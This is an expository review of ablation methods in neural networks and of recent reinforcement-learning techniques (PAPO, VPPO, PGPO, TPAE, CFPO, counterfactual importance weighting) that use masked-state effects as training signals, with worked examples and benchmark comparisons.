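# Are ablation-based counterfactuals reliable enough to serve as training signals?

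## What an ablation counterfactual is and how it becomes a training signal

Ablation means disabling part of a neural network and observing how the output changes, in order to learn what that part does. Researchers also ablate a network's input, for example by blacking out part of an image. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the practice in deep learning to Zeiler and Fergus, who covered regions of a picture and recorded how an image classifier's prediction changed. Other researchers later did the same with text by erasing words. For years researchers used ablation mainly to study models after training. Since 2025, several groups have used the measured change during training, so that a model learns to depend on a source its developers have chosen, such as an image or a step of written reasoning.

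### Components, activations and the run that never happened

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which process these lists in a stack of layers. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes each layer as making two additions to the list at every position in the sequence. First, an attention sublayer, which contains several attention heads working in parallel, adds information gathered from that position and the ones before it. Then a second sublayer, the multilayer perceptron, adds the result of a computation on that position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into an output distribution, which gives the probability that each token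 in the vocabulary comes next. The vocabularies of the two models studied in the paper have about 50,000 tokens. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The same description covers models that accept images, which convert patches of the image into further positions in the sequence.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher singles out, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. Its activation is the value it takes in a particular forward pass.

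A researcher can test what a network would have output without a given component by repeating the forward pass on the same input with the same parameters, overwriting one activation, and computing everything after it from the overwritten value. No such direct test exists for a person or an economy. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses "counterfactual" for any activation that a component would not take on the given input without such an intervention. It connects the practice to David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C. The ordinary run is the full state of the model, and a run with an overwritten activation or with part of the input hidden is a masked state. The ablation effect is the difference between the two outputs.

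### What to write in place of the missing part

A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so an ablation has to write something in its place. The options are easiest to compare on one prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Suppose that one attention head passes on information about the landmark, and that its activation is a single number: 8 on this prompt, and 5 on average over a dataset. (Real activations are long lists of numbers, and all the values here are invented.)

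| Method | What changes | On "The Colosseum is in" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The component's value becomes zero | 8 becomes 0 |
| Mean ablation | The value becomes its average over a dataset | 8 becomes 5 |
| Resample ablation | The value becomes the one from another, randomly drawn example | 8 becomes 4, the head's value on "My sister plays the" |
| Counterfactual-input ablation | The value becomes the one from a matched input that differs in a chosen respect | 8 becomes 2, the head's value on "The Louvre is in" |
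| Input masking | A placeholder replaces part of the input | The model receives "The [blank] is in" |
| Attention blocking | One position can no longer read from another | The position of "in", where the model predicts the next word, gets nothing directly from "Colosseum" |

Zero ablation removes more than mean ablation does. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation on the current input, which are 5 and 3 in the example. Mean ablation removes only the 3. Zero ablation also removes the 5, which later layers may need to work properly even though it carries no information about the Colosseum. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. Averaging over prompts about landmarks therefore keeps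 the information that the subject is a landmark, while averaging over general text mostly removes it.

Counterfactual-input ablation is narrower still. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language, the grammar and the request for a location. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class this method as partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the current prompt, whereas zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Their own proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that harms the output least on average, in order to limit "spoofing", the harm done by inserting misleading information. Counterfactual-input ablation also requires someone to devise a suitable matched input for every task. The literature is inconsistent about names. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" to mean copying activations from a deliberately altered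 prompt, whereas Li and Janson use it only for a random draw, which is clearer.

How much the replacement matters depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and 3% under resampling. The zero-ablation figure was higher because zeroing the rest also deleted parts of the network that pushed against the prediction, so the difference can't be credited to the chosen components. An ablation effect therefore depends on both the component and its replacement, and is hard to interpret if the replacement isn't reported.

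Input masking involves similar choices. Khandoga and colleagues replace a span of written reasoning with the same number of placeholder tokens, so that later tokens keep their positions. For images, *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) typically hides 60% of the patches, and *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) blackens each patch with a probability of one half. Both methods leave a good part of the image visible, so the model receives a damaged image rather than no image.

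Attention blocking changes attention weights, which set how much a position draws from each position it reads. Suppose the final position in the Colosseum prompt gives 0.6 to "Colosseum", 0.2 to itself and 0.1 each to "The" and "is". The researcher sets the score for "Colosseum" to minus infinity just before the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Its weight becomes zero, and the others rise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Geva and colleagues, who call the method attention knockout, blocked the final position from reading the subject of a sentence across a window of neighbouring layers, and the probability of the model's original prediction fell by up to 60%. *Back to the Question* (2026) applies the same intervention to a model that takes images, leaving its parameters and all other connections unchanged. The block closes only the direct route in the chosen layers. If information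 about the Colosseum has already moved to the position of "is", the final position can still read it there.

### Reliance, necessity and sufficiency

Developers who train on ablation effects generally want the model to rely on a particular source. A model relies on a source if, in the full state, it uses the source's information to produce the output, so that the output follows that information when it changes. For example, a model that relies on the name of the landmark answers "Paris" once "Louvre" replaces "Colosseum". Finding the information in the network does not establish reliance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and notes that researchers can often decode a property from activations even though it has no role in producing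 the behaviour. The paper recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

Removing a part and changing it test different things. Removal tests necessity, which is whether the output fails without the part. Sufficiency is whether restoring the part alone recovers the output in a run where it has already failed. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show how far necessity and sufficiency can differ. If an output requires both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not recover it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, and restoring one in a corrupted run fully recovers the output.

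The second circuit is common in practice. For example, a model asked to name the city might draw on both a photograph of the Colosseum and its caption, "Rome". Hiding the photograph doesn't change the answer, because the caption is enough, so the model relies on the photograph without needing it. Mueller calls such cases overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and argues that counterfactual methods systematically miss causes of this kind.

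A component can also be necessary without the model relying on it. Suppose the attention head in the earlier example gave the value 5 on every prompt. It would carry no information about the prompt, yet setting it to zero might ruin the output. Removing almost any large set of components also reduces a network's capacity to some extent. To avoid mistaking this general loss for necessity, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also zero a random set of the same size and composition. They count as necessity only the accuracy lost beyond that control, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. Few training signals include such a comparison. An ablation effect directly measures necessity under one particular replacement, and treating it as a sign of reliance requires further assumptions about the model.

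### From a measurement to a training signal

Most of the methods at issue build on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which a model writes several responses to a problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. *CLIPO* (2026) gives unit tests for code and equivalence checkers for mathematics as examples. A widely used family of algorithms compares each response's reward with the average of its group to get a score called the advantage. The algorithms then make the tokens of above-average responses more probable and those of below-average responses less probable. Every token in a response normally receives the same advantage, and a correct guess based on the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct answer read from the image.

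An ablation effect can add the missing distinction, provided that it takes the form of a number. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Suppose "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers, and the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.9 in the full state and 0.6 in the masked state. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is zero when the two distributions are equal. The order matters, since swapping the two states gives about 0.31 nats. The divergence also has no upper limit. If the masked probability of "Rome" fell to 0.01, the divergence would be about 3.8 nats, and it would keep growing as that probability approached zero.

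Because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, many implementations estimate the divergence from the generated token alone. *PEAR* (2026) divides that token's probability without the image by its probability with the image to get a ratio r, then applies a standard low-variance estimator, r − 1 − ln r. In the example, the estimate is 0.07 when the model generates "Rome" and 1.61 when it generates "Paris". Weighted by how often each token occurs in the full state, their average is the same 0.23.

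The most direct way to train on this number is to put it into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The general form of such a masked-state penalty is

L = L_task − λ · D( p(y | full), p(y | masked) )

where L_task is the ordinary task loss and the positive number λ sets how much the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, a larger divergence lowers the loss, and a model whose masked output stays close to its full output does worse. Wang and colleagues use this form with a partly hidden image, written as a bonus in an objective that training maximises. Their reasoning is that if a response becomes much less probable once the image is damaged, the image must have contributed substantial information to it. Their default coefficient for a small model is 0.02, at which the 0.23 nats of the example would lower the loss by roughly 0.005.

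The alternative is to add no such term to the loss and use the ablation effect only to weight the ordinary update. Huang and colleagues compute the same kind of divergence before each update, from the copy of the model that generated the responses, and then hold it fixed. They use it to scale the advantage of a whole response and to restrict the update to the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) first compresses the divergence with a logarithm and rescales it to between 0 and 1, since a few extreme values would otherwise dominate. Khandoga and colleagues weight steps of written reasoning. They mask a span, measure the drop in the log-probability of the final answer, and convert the drops into weights between 0.5 and 4.

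Another variant includes the ablation's effect in the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to decide whether to intervene. A wrong decision earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, or 1.3 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed the decision.

A penalty and a weight differ mathematically in how they affect the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. A penalty adds a term, λ times the gradient of D, so each update pushes the parameters directly towards a larger divergence. A weight adds no such term. The update still follows the task reward, and the ablation effect only scales how much each response or token counts. Some indirect pressure remains, because training reinforces correct responses with a large measured effect more than the others. Using the ablation effect as a reward creates the same indirect pressure.

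Training can directly push either of the two distributions. In the worked example, if the masked probability of "Rome" drops from 0.6 to 0.3 while the full output stays the same, the divergence rises from 0.23 to 0.79 nats. When a researcher measures a frozen model, the network does not change and nothing pushes the masked output in that direction. Training on the ablation effect changes the network that produces the number. The central question about these methods is whether the number still indicates reliance after thousands of such updates.

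## The case for training on masked counterfactuals

Khandoga and colleagues object that when a reward depends only on the final answer, the filler phrase "Let me think" gets the same update as the calculation "23+45=68". They and several groups working on images all propose removing something from the model, measuring how much the output changes, and weighting training towards whatever made a difference.

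### The argument for intervening

Suppose a model describes a triangle in detail before most of its correct answers. The description may have helped, or the model may have used only the numbers in the question. Descriptions and correct answers would occur together in both cases. Hiding the triangle distinguishes the two, because the answer should become less probable only if the model was using the picture. Khandoga and colleagues present this as an application of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a system and intervening in it. They similarly note that attention weights alone do not establish what affects the answer.

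Ablation also needs no extra supervision. The usual way to score individual reasoning steps is with a process reward model, a second model trained on human annotations or labels from a stronger model. For images, Wang and colleagues describe earlier methods that make a model caption the picture before reasoning, or that use another large model to grade its perception. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, add that a learned grader can itself be gamed. Measuring an ablation effect requires only extra forward passes through the model being trained. For images, one extra pass covers a whole response, and *Not All Tokens See Equally* reports that this adds about 11% to training time. Khandoga and colleagues need a separate pass for every span of reasoning they mask, and their training runs took 32% to 74% longer.

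The rest of the case is empirical. Models trained on ablation effects have usually answered more questions correctly than models trained on the same data and rewards alone.

### How PAPO works

Wang and colleagues introduced PAPO (Perception-Aware Policy Optimization) in 2025, and most later groups working on images use it as a baseline. PAPO adds a masked-state penalty to an existing algorithm, and the paper tests it with two, GRPO and DAPO. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a standard form of the group comparison described earlier, and usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. DAPO, a later variant, drops that penalty and discards questions on which the responses are all correct or all incorrect, since these provide no contrast to learn from.

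In a training step with PAPO, the model writes five responses to a question with an image, and a program marks them right or wrong. The training software then hides 60% of the image's patches, chosen at random, and runs the model again on the same question and the same responses. The model writes nothing new in this second pass. It only assigns probabilities to tokens that it has already written. Each response now has two probabilities, and PAPO takes their ratio:

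r = p(response | question, full image) / p(response | question, masked image)

A ratio well above 1 means that the response became much less probable once the patches disappeared. Wang and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign that the model may be working mainly from the text. PAPO converts the ratio into a score, K = r − 1 − ln r, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

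J = J_task + λ · K − η₁ · H(full) − η₂ · H(masked)

where J_task is the ordinary GRPO or DAPO objective, λ is 0.01 or 0.02 in the main experiments, and the last two terms are entropies.

Wang and colleagues present K as an estimate of the KL divergence between the full and masked states, but their published formula inverts the standard estimator's ratio, which is the masked probability divided by the full one. In the Colosseum example, where the probability of "Rome" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the standard estimator averages 0.23 nats and K averages 0.15. If the probability fell to 0.01 instead, the true divergence would be about 3.8 nats, but K for that token would be 84.5. K therefore gives a much larger bonus than the divergence itself would for making a response improbable in the masked state.

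The entropy terms guard against collapse. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it rose in both states when training increased K so far that the model's output collapsed. Subtracting both entropies encourages the model to keep both distributions concentrated. The main experiments include these terms for the larger GRPO model and both DAPO models, but not for the smaller GRPO models.

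The choice of mask also affected the results. Wang and colleagues preferred hiding patches to adding visual noise because objects often remain recognisable under heavy noise. Hiding random patches worked better than hiding the most prominent ones, as selected by a separate vision model. On vision-dependent tasks, hiding 60% of the patches gave a 3-billion-parameter model a relative gain of 4.5% over GRPO, compared with 2.3% for blackening the whole image. They argue that the gain was smaller because a completely black comparison image encourages the model to attend to the picture regardless of what is in it.

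### What PAPO added to accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images, and later added a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. All the training used ViRL39K, which contains about 39,000 questions with images covering mathematics, science, charts and social topics. They evaluated the models on eight benchmarks, sampling eight answers to each question. They classed a benchmark as vision-dependent if its questions reveal little of what the image contains. The vision-dependent benchmarks were a counting test, a logic test, a test across academic subjects and the vision-centred part of a mathematics benchmark.

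| Model | Algorithm | All tasks (%) | With PAPO (%) | Vision-dependent tasks (%) | With PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 54.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 | 51.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8 | 49.3 | 44.0 | 46.7 |

PAPO raised the average in every row. The gain in percentage points was larger on the vision-dependent tasks for every model except the 7-billion-parameter DAPO model, where the two gains were nearly equal. The paper's summary gives an overall improvement of 4.4% to 17.5%, which is a relative gain averaged over tasks and corresponds to about 2 to 8 percentage points. For vision-dependent tasks it gives 8.0% to 19.1%, but that range covers only the 7-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter models gained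 5.6% and 6.0%.

PAPO's largest gain, eight points, is over a weak baseline. The 7-billion-parameter DAPO model collapsed late in training and finished below the GRPO model of the same size. Wang and colleagues report that PAPO also beat a version of DAPO with added entropy terms. *Not All Tokens See Equally* repeated the comparison on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, using DAPO's best checkpoint from before the collapse, and found an advantage of less than one point, with PAPO at 53.6% and DAPO at 52.7%.

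PAPO's average gain over GRPO at the same size depends heavily on one benchmark. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on vision-dependent tasks. The logic test improved by only half a point. The counting result fits the theory behind PAPO, because counting objects requires looking at the picture.

In a further control, removing GRPO's penalty for drifting from the original model raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 58.8% to 61.3% without PAPO. Adding PAPO brought it to 61.5%, with a small loss on general tasks and a gain of 1.2 points on vision-dependent ones. Much of this model's apparent gain was therefore achievable without ablation. At 3 billion parameters, however, PAPO still added three points to the equivalent baseline.

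Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the new term has an effect when they vary its weight, λ. With the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 47.9% without the term to 48.6% at λ = 0.005, 49.3% at 0.01 and 49.9% at 0.02. A steady rise is harder to attribute to chance than a single favourable comparison. However, the margin for error in choosing λ is small, because the model collapsed at 0.04, only twice the best setting.

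### Weighting the steps of an argument

Khandoga and colleagues apply the idea to written reasoning, with no images involved. Their method, counterfactual importance weighting, starts once the model has written a solution. A pattern-matching program marks up to ten spans, such as arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and whole sentences. The placeholders that replace each span are padding tokens, which normally only fill empty space in a batch of texts. The importance of a span s is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the model's final answer:

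I(s) = ln p(answer | question, reasoning) − ln p(answer | question, reasoning without s)

The method then rescales the importance scores within each solution, so that the least important span gets a weight of 0.5 and the most important a weight of 4. For example, hypothetical scores of 1, 3 and 5 would become weights of 0.5, 2.25 and 4. Tokens outside the marked spans keep a weight of 1, and tokens in the final answer get 1.5. Each token's weight multiplies its advantage in the DAPO update.

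The procedure rescales scores separately for each solution, so scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 would produce the same weights as 1, 3 and 5. The answer in the formula is whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. In a wrong solution, the most important span is therefore the one that did most to produce the error, and training pushes hardest against it.

The scores broadly matched what a reader would consider important. Across 13,737 spans, Khandoga and colleagues found chains of equations in 28% of the spans with the largest effects and in 2.5% of those with small effects. Phrases that set up an equation, such as "let x denote", were more common among spans with small effects. Masking made the answer more probable for 3.5% of spans, typically step headings and restatements of the question.

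The main experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems with 1,319 test questions. Khandoga and colleagues trained three small language models for 500 steps each and repeated every run with three random seeds.

| Model | DAPO (%) | With weighting (%) | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 0.90 | 0.112 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 1.09 | 0.002 |
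| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 0.76 | 0.125 |

The differences amount to 10 to 14 more correct answers on the test. Only the Qwen2.5-3B result is statistically significant at the end of training. When Khandoga and colleagues averaged accuracy over all of training, both Qwen models showed a barely significant advantage (p = 0.035 and 0.049), and the Llama model showed no significant advantage (p = 0.613). With three seeds per model, a real improvement of this size could easily miss significance, so the nonsignificant results are weak evidence either way. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy on all three models, which suggests that the direction of the signal matters.

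Khandoga and colleagues also report faster learning. The weighted models reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100, 125 and 225 steps. These counts may overstate the difference in learning speed, because DAPO's accuracy hardly changed for much of the run. For Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 85.3% over training and ended at 85.6%. When a learning curve is that flat, a model that is half a percentage point more accurate can appear to be several hundred steps ahead.

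The method did not help with code. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the weighted model was 1.1 points ahead of plain DAPO after 25 steps and 2.9 points behind after 250. Its best result was 53.7%, against 54.2% for plain DAPO. Khandoga and colleagues had expected a smaller benefit on code than on mathematics. A mathematics problem ends in a single number, and removing the calculation that produced it should make that number much less probable, whereas a program works only if many parts are right together, so no single span matters as much. They acknowledge that the result could also be due to their pattern-matching program, which detects arithmetic but misses loops, conditions and function calls. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

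### Maximising the effect or weighting by it

PAPO directly trains the model towards a larger ablation effect, while counterfactual importance weighting only scales the ordinary update. Suppose a model misreads an angle in a diagram and reasons correctly from the misreading. Its answer is wrong, but its response depends strongly on the image. PAPO's extra term applies to every response, right or wrong, so it encourages that dependence even while the task reward discourages the response. Under weighting, the response has a negative advantage, and a large ablation effect can strengthen the update against it. Weighting therefore favours dependence on the image only where that dependence goes with correct answers.

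| Method | What it ablates | How it uses the effect |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | 60% of image patches | Maximises it |
| CFPO | Image information that receives high attention | Maximises it |
| Counterfactual importance weighting | Spans of written reasoning | Weights tokens |
| VPPO | About half of the image patches | Selects tokens and weights responses |
| PGPO | The image | Weights tokens |
| TPAE | 60% of image patches | Lowers the advantage of unusual tokens |

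Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO* (Counterfactual Policy Optimization), keep PAPO's objective but change the ablation. They argue that randomly masking the input is too coarse to isolate the details that a line of reasoning depends on, so they intervene inside the attention layers instead. Where a text token gives an image token an attention weight more than two standard deviations above the average, they replace the information the text token would have received with the average over all the image tokens in that layer. As in PAPO, training then maximises the difference between the normal and altered outputs.

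Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ViRL39K and measured average accuracies across ten benchmarks of 55.6% for DAPO, 57.2% for PAPO and 58.5% for CFPO. With GRPO as the underlying algorithm, the averages were 53.9% for GRPO alone, 54.6% for PAPO and 55.3% for CFPO. When they used the average text token as the replacement instead of the average image token, the gain over GRPO vanished. A CFPO training step took about 1,000 seconds, compared with 650 for GRPO, because the intervention interrupts optimised attention code.

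VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization), Huang and colleagues' method, is the leading example of selection. It updates only the 40% of tokens whose predictions change most when the image is damaged, and it gives more weight to responses with a high average change. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, again with ViRL39K, it raised DAPO's average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.5%. On the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose less, from 63.5% to 64.6%. The 19.2% improvement in the paper's introduction is measured against the smaller model before any reinforcement learning, and plain GRPO had already achieved most of it.

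Huang and colleagues also tested whether VPPO works simply because it updates fewer tokens. They trained one model on a random 40% of tokens and another on the 40% where the model's predictions were most uncertain. Random selection scored 54.8%, slightly below ordinary DAPO, and selection by uncertainty scored 55.7%. Selection by ablation effect alone, without the weighting of whole responses, scored 57.1%. Since all three versions discarded the same share of tokens, the ablation effect must have carried information about which tokens were worth training on.

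*Not All Tokens See Equally* replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a sliding scale. Its method, PGPO (Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization), starts from the token scores between 0 and 1 described earlier. Tokens that score below 0.4 get a reduced weight, and tokens above it get a weight that rises to 3. PGPO then rescales the weights to average 1 over the response, which keeps the total size of the update the same. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PGPO scored 54.7%, against 52.7% for DAPO and 54.1% for VPPO. On one mathematics benchmark with the smaller model, suppressing tokens that depend little on the image raised accuracy by 1.6 points on its own, while only boosting the others raised it by 0.3.

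Zhang and Liao question whether a large ablation effect is a good sign. They collected 12,800 responses from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared each token's dependence on the image with the model's uncertainty about that token. In correct responses, uncertainty fell as dependence rose, but in wrong responses it stayed high regardless of dependence. Human annotators examined 200 of the most unusual tokens from wrong responses and attributed 68.5% of them to misreadings of the image, which suggests that a model can depend on an image and still get it wrong.

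Their method, TPAE (Token-level Perception-grounded Advantage Estimation), therefore uses correct responses as a reference. It records each token's combinations of dependence and uncertainty in those responses, and lowers the advantage of any token that falls far outside that range. The rule can penalise a token for too much dependence as well as too little. With DAPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TPAE raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 48.7%. On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, it added 2.5 points. *PRPO* (2026) raises a related concern, that VPPO may amplify noise by choosing tokens with a single measure, and combines dependence with a second measure, visual inconsistency.

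### Comparisons on equal terms

Accuracy figures are hard to compare across these papers because each team chose its own benchmarks. PAPO's score on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, ranges from about 43% to 63% depending on the paper. Within each row below, the base model and training data are the same, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Comparison by | Base model | Training data | Without ablation (%) | PAPO (%) | VPPO (%) | The team's own method (%) |
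|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ViRL39K | 55.6 (DAPO) | 57.2 | – | 58.5 (CFPO) |
| *Not All Tokens See Equally* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ViRL39K | 43.8 (DAPO) | 45.2 | 45.3 | 46.0 (PGPO) |
| *Not All Tokens See Equally* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ViRL39K | 52.7 (DAPO) | 53.6 | 54.1 | 54.7 (PGPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMFineReason | 43.7 (GRPO) | 43.4 | 44.2 | 45.2 (PACE) |
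| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | MMFineReason | 54.8 (GRPO) | 55.4 | 57.3 | 58.5 (PACE) |
| Zhang and colleagues | InternVL3.5-4B | MMFineReason | 46.9 (GRPO) | 46.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 (PACE) |

Some other comparisons are less controlled. Zhang and Liao evaluated PAPO and VPPO models with the same procedure as their own and found TPAE ahead by 2.3 and 1.1 points, but they trained with 16 responses per question, whereas Wang and colleagues used five. Yu and colleagues report a lead of 6.6 points over PAPO on Qwen3-VL-2B, but they copied PAPO's figures from the original paper rather than measuring them again.

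In every row of the table, the team's own method does best, so the columns for methods the team did not invent are more informative. The last three rows are especially valuable because they use different training data from the usual. In those rows, from *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained all the methods for 200 steps on a set of difficult problems. PAPO beat GRPO by half a point on one model and trailed it by about a third of a point on the other two. VPPO beat GRPO on all three, by 2.4 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and by about half a point on the others.

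These results modestly favour weighting over maximising. Wang and colleagues found that the best value of λ depends on the model's size and the underlying algorithm, so a shared configuration may have put PAPO at a disadvantage. Differences of a third or half a point could also be due to chance. In the GSM8K experiments, accuracy under plain DAPO had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points between seeds. Sampling eight answers per question, as the image papers do, reduces evaluation noise but does not measure variation between training runs.

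Weighting tokens can also make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues' own method, PACE, gives a copy of the model a hint containing either the correct answer or a wrong one, and weights tokens by how much the hint changes their probability, with and without the image. When they instead weighted tokens by the difference in their log-probability with and without the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy fell to 51.1%, below both the 54.8% it reached with GRPO and its 52.1% before training.

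They attribute the failure to drift. As training proceeds, the model becomes more confident whenever it has the image, so the difference grows even for tokens whose real dependence on the image has not changed. VPPO is less exposed to drift because it ranks the tokens within a response, and a shift common to all of them doesn't change their order. The two methods also assign blame differently, which may matter as much. PACE reduces the blame on high-scoring tokens in a wrong response, so scoring by the plain image difference would protect the tokens that depended most on the image, whereas VPPO concentrates the blame on them. If Zhang and Liao are right that many errors begin with a misread image, protecting those tokens would leave the misreadings largely uncorrected.

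## The objection that ablated states are off-distribution

Training on an ablation effect assumes that masking a source shows how the model would behave without it. The usual objection is that masked states are off-distribution. Nothing like them occurred in training, so the output may change because the state is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing.

Suppose a component takes the value 9 on prompts about people and 11 on prompts about places. Zero ablation writes 0, which the later layers have never received. Mean ablation writes 10, which is also new to them, but it lies between two values they normally receive and is unlikely to cause much trouble. Now suppose the two values are −10 and +10. The mean is then 0, so zero and mean ablation both write 0, which is far from anything the component produces. Resample ablation always writes −10 or +10. But if a second component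 also tracks people and places and keeps its original value, the later layers may receive "person" from one and "place" from the other, a combination that no real prompt would cause.

Training shapes how a network responds only to the states that occur during training, and nothing ensures that it will respond sensibly to others. A large ablation effect could therefore mean either that the model needed the removed information or that its later layers could not process the replacement.

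### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the current prompt, and spoofing, which is harm caused by the replacement value. For instance, if a head's value is replaced with its value from the Louvre prompt, the model may confidently answer "Paris", whereas a model that merely lacked the landmark would spread its probability over several cities. The replacement may also conflict with the rest of the state, as in the example of people and places, and the later layers may then produce activations that never arose in training.

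Li and Janson isolate the effect of deleting a component by asking how well the model could have performed without it if every other part had stayed the same. Let g(a) be the average loss over a dataset with the component fixed at the value a. The loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's, for example by KL divergence. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean value.

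They also prove that no other input-independent replacement has a smaller effect. Take any replacement A that does not depend on the prompt. It may be random, as in resample ablation, or always the same, as in zero and mean ablation. Because A is independent of the prompt, the average loss in the cases where A equals a is simply g(a). The overall effect of the ablation is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible draws. No draw can give less than g(a*), so the average can't either:

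effect of the ablation = E[ g(A) ] ≥ g(a*)

All these methods delete everything the component conveyed about the prompt, so any harm beyond g(a*) must come from spoofing. g(a*) may also include some spoofing, because every available constant might mislead the model a little. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual-input ablation, whose replacement value depends on the prompt and can leak information about it.

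Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI. They used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each attention head and multilayer perceptron, they divided the optimal effect by the effect of every other method. They also calculated the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the components and the ranking from counterfactual-input ablation, which replaces the names with others and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

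| Method | Optimal effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual-input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual-input ablation | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing thus made up at least 89% of the zero-ablation effect, 67% of the mean-ablation effect and 82% of the resample-ablation effect. Resample ablation did worse than mean ablation even though it uses only values that the component actually takes, which is consistent with the worry about contradictory states.

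A masked-state penalty rewards the whole divergence. If zero-ablating a typical component moves the output by 1 nat, missing information accounts for at most 0.11 nats of it. Training could increase the divergence by making the model use the component more or by making it react more strongly to a zero, and the loss rewards both equally, even though developers care about the first. This doesn't mean that 89% of the training pressure is wasted, because a term's share of the divergence need not equal its share of the gradient.

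Methods that only weight tokens are less exposed to this objection. If spoofing inflated every effect by the same factor, the relative weights would stay the same. But the rank correlations suggest that the inflation is uneven, at least under zero ablation, which ranks components noticeably differently from counterfactual-input ablation.

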